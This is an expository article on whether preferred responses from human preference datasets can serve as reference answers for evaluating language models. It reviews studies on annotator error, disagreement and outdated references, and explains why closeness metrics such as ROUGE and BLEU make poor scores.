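Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what ratings add by training otherwise identical reward models on the HelpSteer ratings. One version learned both the differences between responses to a prompt and the average rating for that prompt, while another learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version that learned the averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher on held-out prompts. But it ranked pairs slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%), so someone choosing a model for filtering by its accuracy on pairs would have picked the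 wrong one.

*WildReward* (2026) derives ratings from what users write after receiving a response, rather than from paid annotators. It sorts this feedback into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trains a reward model to predict the level instead of the winner of a pair.

Ratings and comparisons can also complement each other. In a study of experts judging paintings, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) fits a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, and adds a penalty for scores that stray from the experts' median ratings. The penalty is necessary because ties don't fix the level. In this model, the probability of a tie is

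P(tie) = ν exp((r_A + r_B)/2) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + ν exp((r_A + r_B)/2))

where ν reflects how readily the experts declare a tie. Adding c to both scores multiplies every term by exp(c), which cancels as before. A tie between two masterpieces is therefore indistinguishable from a tie between two failures. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a simple way to separate them, which is to replace the tie button with two buttons, "both good" and "both bad".

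### "Both are bad" votes

A vote against both responses fixes the level because it compares them with something outside the pair. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, model this as a choice with an extra option, rejecting everything, whose score is zero by definition. For two responses,

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

In the earlier example, scores of 2 and 1 imply that 9% of people reject both responses, while scores of −3 and −4 imply that 94% do. In both cases, 73% of the people who choose a response prefer the first. Adding 5 to both scores in the second pair would now lower the predicted rejection rate from 94% to 9%, which is far too low. A positive score now means that people are more likely to choose the response than to reject everything.

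Rho and Lee tried this on simulated choices about film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. When their system generated one response for each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable ones. When the system picked the highest-scoring of 32 responses, the number rose to 210, because more attempts gave the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response. Generating the responses in two batches of 16 and applying a stricter bar cut this to 63. The experiment shows that the method can work under favorable conditions, since the simulated judges chose by the same formula that the reward model assumed. Real annotators may not follow that formula as closely.

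Chatbot Arena provides real votes of this kind. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes the site's public log of 1,795,852 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Users voted "both are bad" in 17.0% of cases and declared a tie in 18.7%. A smaller Arena dataset used in *DIAL* (2026), with answers from early models such as Alpaca and the first GPT-4, has 1,494 "both are bad" votes in 7,738 records, or 19.3%. If the site had forced a choice, each of these pairs would have produced a preferred response even though the user thought neither was acceptable.

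The remaining votes still don't show that the winner is good, and some datasets discourage annotators from rejecting both responses. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose a winner if both responses could be improved but had no critical error, which is a much lower standard than an evaluator needs for a reference answer.

People also become harder to satisfy over time. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even though the model versions never changed. The increase was similar when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared when they followed the same voters over time. But people's preferences between responses were stable in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

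Absolute judgments measure how good a response is, which comparisons don't, but they are less stable because they depend on when people made them. A response that users accepted in 2023 might not have been acceptable to them a year later. Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by measuring it on other pairs of unchanged models from the same month and subtracting it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Evaluators who use absolute judgments should therefore record their dates and keep some fixed responses for people to judge again.

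### Anchor responses

A fixed response can also set the level within a prompt, if someone knows how good it is. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues define a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen anchor. The probability of this is

P(y is good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, anchor))))

and c(x) cancels, because the anchor answers the same prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the anchor. This works because the quality of a refusal is known in advance, at least in that one respect, for nearly any prompt.

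It doesn't work for helpfulness prompts, where beating a refusal is weak evidence that a response is good. For these prompts, the team generated 64 responses to each one and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. That is a reasonable target for training, but its quality depends on the model that wrote the responses, as with any percentile.

A ranking can also anchor its scores to a fixed point that doesn't indicate how good the responses are. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes how LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, fixes Mixtral 8x7B's score at 1114 and calculates all other models' scores relative to it. This makes scores from different months comparable, but 1114 is arbitrary, and the ranking would be the same if every model's answers were unacceptable.

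For a preference dataset, a useful anchor would be a response that a qualified person had judged and that annotators had then compared with the others. The anchor doesn't have to be excellent. If an expert finds a response barely adequate and people consistently prefer another one, that is some evidence that the other is at least adequate too. But an anchor for the wine stain prompt doesn't help with the bus route prompt, so someone has to judge at least one response to every prompt unless a stock response can serve as the anchor.

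## Whether the preferred response is good enough to be the standard

Some preferred responses are good enough to use as references when judged on their own. Others fall short because annotators overlooked an error or disagreed about which response was better, because the rejected response was even worse, or because newer models now give better answers.

### Errors that annotators miss

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, and calls such links probably one of the simplest "lies" to debunk. The workers weren't doing their job badly, because the researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts. But since workers often preferred responses with dead links, an evaluator can't assume that anyone checked the dates or dosages in a preferred response.

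Some errors are much harder to notice. Bai and colleagues reproduce their model's account of the origin of the word "gaol", which traces it through Old French to Medieval Latin and reads well. The account contains subtle mistakes that they think most readers would probably miss without consulting reference material. They conclude that human feedback stops penalizing a model's errors once they are subtle enough.

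*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much annotators miss. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error. The team estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text had much less effect, so a response could contain either and still get a good rating.

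The team also tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. They instructed the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They asked the crowdworkers to look for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google, and carefully checked a smaller set of responses themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

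| Instruction to the model | Responses in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In responses produced without any instruction about tone, the researchers found errors at nearly five times the rate the crowdworkers did. For authoritative responses, the researchers' rate was eleven times the crowdworkers'. The researchers found the most errors in these responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest. The cautious responses were often shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

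This matters for reference answers because people also tend to like assertive responses. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that better responses may simply seem more assertive. They also acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased, but the gap is so large that moderate bias would be unlikely to explain it.

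Asking annotators separately about accuracy may not solve the problem. As an attention check, the team included some responses the model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though an off-topic statement can still be true. A bad overall impression seems to have made them suspect errors, and a good one may well make annotators suspect fewer.

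Reward models can have a similar weakness. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how US presidential elections work, with two human-written responses. One admitted ignorance and suggested Google. The other fluently explained the system but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. The reward model strongly preferred the wrong explanation. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because it had trained only on responses written by models. Correcting the label wouldn't have produced a reference answer, because the honest response doesn't explain how the elections work.

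### Mistakes and differences in taste

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor, but they suspect the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

To see what this could mean for the labels, suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that two people each find it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

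agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 63% implies that a is about 0.75, so about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the workers' labels would be wrong.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did better by training labelers closely on a single task, summarizing Reddit posts. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on the comparisons with enough labels. When the researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed in about 95% of cases. Some of that agreement may be deference, but it suggests that people can settle many disagreements by pointing out what someone overlooked or clarifying the task.

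A preferred response may be good enough to serve as a reference even when annotators disagree about it. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data, each with 22 votes. In one, two similar summaries of a question about a road trip got 11 votes each. In the other, all 22 people preferred a clear summary of someone's relationship problem to a garbled one. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two texts. Either road trip summary might make a decent reference answer, even though the choice between them is arbitrary. Conversely, a unanimous vote may only show that the other response was terrible.

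The calculation above also assumes that a right answer exists, which isn't true if people want different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, attributes disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation from random variation. It lists annotators' preferences and their errors as distinct causes. If one annotator missed a false statement, someone can correct the mistake and everyone should then accept the result. But if one annotator wants a short answer and another wants a long one, no single reference answer will be best for both.

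Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how common each kind of disagreement is in *Diverging Preferences*. They used individual annotators' judgments from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs in which every preference was slight. Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more likely causes for each disagreement.

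| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got responses of 356 and 53 words. Either could suit some readers. More than 75% of the disagreements between annotators involved matters such as style or an unclear prompt. This percentage is approximate because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes.

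A study of disagreement can't detect an error that every annotator missed, so these findings don't show that errors are a minor problem. The results of Hosking and colleagues suggest that such oversights could be common. Agreement among annotators is therefore good evidence of what they like, but much weaker evidence that the response is true.

How researchers ask for a judgment also affects the result. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 records from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set. Two annotators judged each record. Each annotator rated responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, choosing one or stating no preference. The instructions asked about "quality" without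 defining it.

The study found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, though developers often assume they are. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for individual ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. In the comparisons, two annotators made the same choice 59% of the time and picked opposite responses 19% of the time. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred preferences from the ratings, these figures were 54% and 14%.

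People weren't very consistent with themselves either. The preference implied by someone's ratings matched their direct choice in only 60% of cases, and was the opposite in 12%. The records that people seriously disagreed about when rating responses were mostly different from those they seriously disagreed about when comparing them. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. Individual ratings are more useful for someone who needs reference answers, because they were about as reliable as comparisons and also indicate whether a response is any good.

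Filtering out the records with serious disagreement removed 10% to 13% of the data and raised kappa to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for comparisons. Removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the remaining responses are good. The filter can also discard prompts with several good answers.

### When both responses are poor

A preference label can be accurate even when the preferred response is poor. This problem is worst for harmful prompts, where workers were trying to make the assistant fail. Chehbouni and colleagues found only 11.8% of the chosen responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data acceptable, and they call a comparison between two harmful responses an "illusion of choice".

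A simple calculation shows how much depends on the models that wrote the responses. If a model gives an acceptable response to a prompt with probability q, and its responses are independent, the chance of at least one acceptable response among K is

1 − (1 − q)^K

Suppose also that the chosen response is always acceptable when the pair contains an acceptable one. A success rate of 11.8% for pairs would then imply that q is about 6%. With nine responses instead of two, the chance that at least one is acceptable would rise to 43%. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because responses from one model tend to share faults.

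The audit may be too strict in some cases. Chehbouni and colleagues didn't question the workers' ideas of what was harmful, and they labeled a response acceptable only if the assistant refused to engage. But some of the prompts were innocuous, including one about what to write while eating alphabet soup, and a normal answer to that question could be a good response. This objection doesn't apply to the prompts about theft, violence or drugs, and the many responses in which the model failed to answer properly would be useless as references for either kind of prompt.

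For a harmful request, a good reference answer usually has to decline, explain why, and perhaps offer help with a legitimate need behind the request. Annotators can prefer a nonsensical response to a harmful one even though it does none of this. If an evaluator used the nonsensical response as the reference, a model that declined politely would lose points for differing from it.

### When newer models give better answers

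A preferred response may have been good when annotators chose it but be a poor standard now. Suppose the preferred response to a question about a mild burn is "Hold it under cool water." A newer model might add that the cooling should last about 20 minutes, that ice can make the injury worse, and that a large burn needs medical attention. A person comparing the two would probably prefer the new response, but a score based on similarity to the old one could penalize every addition.

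A reference answer is most likely to become outdated when the prompt is open-ended, because a better model can give a more complete or clearer answer. The solution to an arithmetic problem, by contrast, stays correct however much models improve.

Human-written answers can also be worse than a model's. Stiennon and colleagues compared their models' summaries with the ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts, which served as the dataset's references. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time and, after the team controlled for length, those of a larger model about 65% of the time. They gave the highest possible score to 45% of the larger model's summaries, compared with 23% of the references. In a separate test on news articles, labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. These results don't show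 that models could outperform careful writers in 2020, since Reddit users summarizing their posts weren't trying to write exemplary answers, even though researchers had been using their summaries as standards.

Hosking and colleagues found a smaller difference when people rated reference texts alongside responses from four models. Raters who had first looked for specific errors gave the references the lowest average rating, but by only 0.01 points. Raters who judged only quality placed the references third out of five.

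For Anthropic's comparison, Bai and colleagues hired freelance writers with good reviews, showed them examples and asked them to write fairly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They then removed the final response from each conversation and had two of their models write 17 replacements each. To avoid selecting unusually good replacements, they used each model's median response by reward model score. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's responses to the writers' 56% of the time (57% in the paper's overview), and those of a model trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

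Bai and colleagues urge caution about this result. Many of the writers' prompts seemed to them to be "softball questions", and they thought they could easily have found questions on which people would do better. The crowdworkers may also have missed errors, as the dead links suggest. But the writers' answers weren't always good. One writer began an answer about fracking by admitting to not knowing exactly how it works, then gave a statistic that Bai and colleagues considered arguably misleading.

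More recent evidence comes from medicine, where experts wrote the human answers. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, as well as responses of their own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working without AI scored lower than models from September 2024, but could improve those models' responses by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outperformed the physicians without any editing. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in chat form, so the format may favor the models.

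A harder version followed in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that responses from physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT built for clinical work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.

These scores depend on rubrics, but physicians who read the responses reached a similar conclusion. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote responses without AI, and a separate panel compared them with responses from several generations of models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than both the physicians and the older models on all the criteria, which included accuracy and completeness. It also found that the physicians more often missed warning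 signs or failed to ask for information they needed. An evaluator who used the physicians' answers as references could therefore penalize a model for noticing a warning sign the physician had missed.

### When a preferred response can serve as a reference

The medical results also support the view that a preferred response can be good enough to be the standard. If physicians prefer a strong recent model's response to one that another physician wrote with unlimited time, that response may well be an excellent answer. Newer models also make fewer factual errors for annotators to miss. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Someone collecting preference data today with strong models and qualified annotators could reasonably expect far more usable responses than Anthropic's 2022 data contains.

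Strong models make it harder for annotators to pick the better response. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the best labelers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, while the weakest labelers agreed with them 65% of the time on the hardest ones, which were between two outputs of the same trained model. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate when both responses had high scores. This is a bigger problem for training than for choosing references, because which response won matters much less if both are excellent.

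A response can beat the alternatives and still not be good enough to serve as a reference. The clinical version of ChatGPT outscored every physician group and model it faced in the 2026 test, but its score of 59.0 was well short of full marks. Before its release, doctors also tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and The Decoder reports that they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. These absolute judgments by qualified people are more direct evidence of quality, but they don't establish that the responses were complete enough to serve as references.

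An evaluator can check whether a set of preferred responses is good enough by having qualified people review each one on its own. The reviewers should not know which response won, since that could bias them in its favor. They should check factual claims against sources rather than rely on their impression, especially when a response sounds confident. Before reading a response, they should also write down what a good answer needs, because omissions are easy to overlook in well-written text.

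If there are too many responses to review, reviewers can estimate how common failures are from a random sample. If they find no unacceptable responses in a sample of 300, the true share is probably below 1%, because a share of 1% would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. This estimate is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgments. The evaluator should also sample difficult or harmful prompts separately, since a low overall failure rate could hide many failures among them.

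Reviewers should also read the rejected response. If both responses are correct and differ only in length or format, the evaluator can keep both as references or change the prompt to specify what the user wants. If reviewers disagree about a fact, they should settle it before accepting either response.

The evaluator should have reviewers compare the proposed references with answers from several current models, without telling them which is which. If the reviewers often prefer the new answers because these are more accurate or complete, the references are already out of date. References that pass will need the same comparison when better models appear.

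## Why closeness to the preferred response is a poor score

Scoring responses by how close they come to a preferred response would be misleading on many prompts, even if reviewers had found the preferred response accurate, complete and up to date. Another good answer may share almost nothing with it, and changing a word or two can be enough to turn it into a bad answer.

### Four responses about apple slices

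In an invented preference record, a user asks how to stop apple slices from turning brown, and an annotator compares two responses:

- Preferred: "Toss the slices in lemon juice and keep them in a sealed container."
- Rejected: "Put the slices in a bowl and keep them in the fridge."

The preferred response is good advice, because acid slows the reaction that turns apples brown and a sealed container limits their contact with air. The table shows how four responses, including the rejected one, score against the preferred response.

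| Response | Quality | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Toss the slices in baking soda and keep them in a sealed container." | Wrong, since baking soda is alkaline and tends to speed up browning | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| "Put the slices in a bowl and keep them in the fridge." | Weak, since the slices stay exposed to air | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| "Lemon juice stops browning, so coat the apple pieces with it and store them airtight." | Good, and the same method as the reference | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 |
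| "Soak them in salted water for ten minutes, then rinse." | Good, but a different method | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |

The harmful advice scores highest and the two good answers score lowest. The response about baking soda has 13 words, as does the reference, so there is no brevity penalty. Eleven of its words match the reference, as do 9 of its 12 word pairs, 7 of its 11 three-word sequences and 5 of its 10 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four proportions is 0.67. The response about salted water has only the words "them" and "in" in common with the reference. Adding one to the counts for the longer sequences, a common form of smoothing, raises the two zeros in the last column to 0.13 and 0.11 but doesn't change the order.

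A better measure of closeness would fix only part of this. BERTScore would probably give the reworded lemon juice advice more credit, since "pieces" and "slices" mean nearly the same thing here. It could help less with the salted water answer, which recommends a different method, and it might give baking soda partial credit because it is also a kitchen ingredient. An LLM judge may correctly reject baking soda, but to accept salted water it has to rely on its own knowledge even though the reference recommends something else.

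Adding references mainly helps with answers that somebody thought of in advance. If the evaluator added the salted water response as a second reference, that response would get a full score. But the baking soda response would still get a BLEU of 0.67 and would outscore most methods missing from the references, such as holding the slices together with a rubber band.

### What the annotator's choice leaves open

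The annotator's choice shows that the preferred response was better as a whole, but not whether the annotator valued the lemon juice, valued the sealed container or just dislikes cold apples. A closeness score rewards resemblance to every part of the response, whether or not that part affected the choice. ROUGE-1 counts all 13 words equally, and 8 of them also appear in the rejected response. Those 8 words can hardly explain the preference, but they provide 8/13 of the available credit. "Lemon juice" provides only 2/13, so replacing the essential ingredient lowers the score very little.

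Real preference pairs probably have the same problem, because both responses often come from the same model, as in much of Anthropic's data, and share its habits. If both begin by complimenting the user's question, a new response will score higher for doing the same.

Comparisons contain information about which features matter, but it is spread over many records. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned any of it by reversing the roles of the people in reference summaries of Reddit posts, as if "she left him" became "he left her". The larger reward model scored the original summary higher 97% of the time, and the smaller one 93%. Such a change can keep nearly all the same words, so it would barely affect a ROUGE-1 score. The reward models had learned to detect it from tens of thousands of comparisons between a better summary and a worse one. An evaluator who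 keeps only the preferred text from each record discards those comparisons.

### Averages over many prompts

One might reply that evaluators care about average scores over hundreds of prompts, where bad luck on individual prompts should even out. This is partly right. Say that each prompt has five equally good methods, and that a response scores 0.6 if it uses the same method as the reference and 0.1 if it uses another. A model that picks a method at random then averages

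0.6 × 1/5 + 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.20

Every model that picks this way loses the same amount, so a better model can still score higher. But a model trained on text from the same source as the references may use the reference's method half the time. Its average would be 0.35, although its answers are no better. Adding more prompts would only measure this unfair advantage more precisely.

So closeness scores should work best for comparing models that differ widely in quality and have no special resemblance to the references. They should work much worse for comparing similar models trained on the same preference dataset by different methods.

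### Translation, stories and news summaries

The number of good answers a prompt allows depends heavily on the task. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared four tasks for which people had rated machine-written texts. They checked how well the scores of two LLM judges agreed with these ratings, with and without a human-written reference. The judges were GPT-4 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that the team had trained on GPT-4's evaluations.

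The team measured agreement by Kendall correlation. If there are no ties, this is

τ = (pairs of texts in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A judge that orders every pair as people do scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100. "Data to text" means turning structured data into sentences.

| Task | GPT-4, no reference | GPT-4, with reference | Tuned Llama, no reference | Tuned Llama, with reference | BLEU |
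|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 34.6 | 41.5 | 30.8 | 35.8 | 14.5 |
| Summarization | 31.8 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 34.1 | 10.7 |
| Data to text | 38.0 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 23.1 |
| Story generation | 23.8 | 17.6 | 25.7 | 8.8 | −1.9 |

References helped both judges with translation but hurt them with stories. Excluding ties, the tuned Llama ordered 63% of story pairs as people did without a reference and 54% with one, where guessing would give 50%. BLEU's correlation with human judgments of the stories was slightly negative, so stories that shared more wording with the human-written one were no better.

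Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of harm to what they call the "one-to-many" problem, in which valid responses score poorly when they don't resemble the reference. A story's opening is compatible with many endings, while a translation has to follow its source. Bad references don't seem to be the reason, since Zhang and colleagues describe the human-written stories as high-quality.

Averaging over different tasks can hide the problem. GPT-4's average correlation across all four tasks was 32.1 without references and 32.2 with them, so references appear to make no difference.

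The same paper shows that a reference becomes more useful as responses get closer to it. The team took open-ended questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human preferences between responses, and used GPT-4's answer to each question as the reference. They counted the response with the higher BERTScore as the winner. This method agreed with people more often when the responses were more similar to the reference, while a reference-free judge did about equally well regardless of similarity. The team's solution is to revise the response being evaluated and use the revised version as the reference.

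In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that a correct reference can even spoil the benefit of better evidence. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find factual errors in news summaries and scored its verdicts on 632 sentences, of which human annotators had labeled 320 as wrong and 312 as correct. They gave the model each summary alone, with the original article, with a human-written reference summary, or with both.

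| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences it flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| The reference | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| The article and the reference | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of wrong sentences that the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences that it left alone, so guessing gives 0.5. Precision is the share of the judge's complaints that pointed to a real error. The article raised precision by 0.195, and adding the reference removed 0.160 (82%) of that gain.

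When the judge had the reference summary as well as the article, it caught 93% of the errors, compared with 84% when it had only the article, but it also wrongly flagged more than twice as many correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues think it flagged these sentences because a true statement looks unsupported if the reference leaves it out. They also suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for the right passage, though they didn't test this explanation. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same results, but every run used the same dataset and judge.

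The result was very different for questions with a single correct answer. The researchers gave the same judge 500 pairs of correct and false answers. Its balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the background knowledge needed to answer the question, and 0.645 with neither. They point out that the reference helps partly because a correct answer to such a question simply repeats it. They consider the share of false answers caught a fairer comparison. The judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the background knowledge.

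The baseline of 0.645, for which the judge saw the question and the answer, may also make the reference look more valuable than it is. When the judge saw only the answer, its balanced accuracy rose to 0.79, and it wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers instead of 54%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and treat it as a reference, although the wording of the two prompts also differed. If they are right, a judge given no reference may still reject an unexpected answer.

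Few prompts in preference datasets are of this favorable kind. Those behind InstructGPT's reward model, for example, were mostly open-ended.

### ROUGE and labelers' choices between summaries

Preference data allows a more direct test. An evaluator can score both responses in a pair by their closeness to a reference and check whether people preferred the one with the higher score. The reference can't be the preferred response from the same pair, because that response would match itself perfectly and always score higher.

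Stiennon and colleagues could instead use the Reddit users' own summaries as references, and they measured closeness to them with ROUGE. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same settings, so differences in model quality couldn't raise ROUGE's agreement with labelers. The table shows how often several methods agreed with a labeler's choice. The reward model and the models that wrote the summaries each had 6.7 billion parameters.

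| Method of choosing | Pairs from the supervised model | Pairs from the model trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| The longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

ROUGE predicted labelers' preferences no better than picking the longer summary did for the supervised model's summaries, and no better than chance for the feedback-trained model's. The feedback-trained model's pairs were also harder for people to judge, and labelers agreed with each other on 60.4% of them, with a standard error of almost 6 points. The reward model still agreed with labelers on 62.3% of these pairs, with a standard error of about 2 points, so there was a difference to detect.

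Poor references probably explain some of ROUGE's failure, because labelers often preferred a model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written. The problem was similar for news articles, where ROUGE agreed with labelers on 55.2% of pairs and summary length agreed on 62.4%. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 news articles for which labelers had rated the first three sentences far above the reference summary. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, and ten added information that wasn't in the article. A new summary could raise its ROUGE score by repeating these faults. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rates how much of ROUGE's failure comes from poor references and how much from using closeness as the measure.

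Comparisons between models show more clearly that resembling the references raises a model's score. On Reddit posts, labelers clearly preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries, but these models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones. The smaller feedback-trained model beat the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

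On news articles, the feedback-trained models had higher ROUGE scores than the supervised ones when both had trained only on Reddit data, and labelers also preferred them. But supervised models trained on the news references had much higher ROUGE scores than either. Labelers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter one only slightly above the feedback-trained model of the same size, at 5.40 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The news-trained model's summaries were also longer, which may explain some of the difference in ROUGE.

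Selecting summaries by ROUGE also worked poorly. The team generated up to 2,048 summaries per post with a supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of candidates grew, the labeler-judged quality of the selected summaries peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than when the team used a reward model to select them.

### BLEU on Anthropic's data

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) used BLEU to evaluate models on Anthropic's preference data. To compare ways of training on preferences, they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-7B by six different methods. They also tested five models without training them on this data. For each model, they reported BLEU as a measure of text quality and the average score from a reward model as a measure of human preference.

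Song and colleagues almost certainly used the preferred response as the reference. They don't say so when they describe their metrics, but each record in the dataset has only two responses, and they call the preferred one "Golden".

| Group | Model or method | BLEU | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on this data | LLaMA-7B | 13.13 | 38.94 |
| | Curie | 16.99 | 48.71 |
| | Alpaca-7B | 19.12 | 52.72 |
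| | ChatGLM | 21.99 | 61.27 |
| | ChatGPT | 22.56 | 68.48 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on this data | RRHF | 20.91 | 52.25 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 21.19 | 48.93 |
| | Preference Ranking Optimization | 21.54 | 55.35 |
| | Supervised training on preferred responses | 21.80 | 48.83 |
| | DPO | 22.62 | 52.75 |
| | Chain of Hindsight | 24.06 | 45.00 |

BLEU and the reward model rank the first five models in the same order. These models differ greatly in quality, from a language model with no instruction tuning to ChatGPT. The two rankings no longer agree on the six fine-tuned models. Chain of Hindsight, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses marked with opposite keywords, has the lowest reward of the six but the highest BLEU, above ChatGPT's. The correlation between BLEU and reward across the six methods is about −0.59. Without Chain of Hindsight it is about 0.14, so the negative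 correlation is due to that one method.

The results for supervised training suggest why BLEU is misleading here. Training LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses closed 92% of its gap with ChatGPT in BLEU, but only 33% of the gap in reward. The model learned to sound like the responses in the dataset without becoming nearly as good as ChatGPT.

Preference Ranking Optimization also trains the model partly to reproduce the preferred response. When Song and colleagues removed this part of the training, BLEU fell from 21.54 to 9.85, but the average reward only from 55.35 to 53.25. They interpret the drop in BLEU as a loss of text quality, which could be partly true, since a reward model may not penalize awkward writing. But BLEU would also fall if the model merely stopped imitating the references' wording, and these scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

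On the harmlessness records, Preference Ranking Optimization had the lowest BLEU of the six methods (12.05) and the highest reward (62.96). Removing the imitation part lowered BLEU further, to 6.94, and raised the reward to 67.20. Most of the chosen responses that Chehbouni and colleagues checked in this subset were unacceptable, so a good model's responses should often differ from them.

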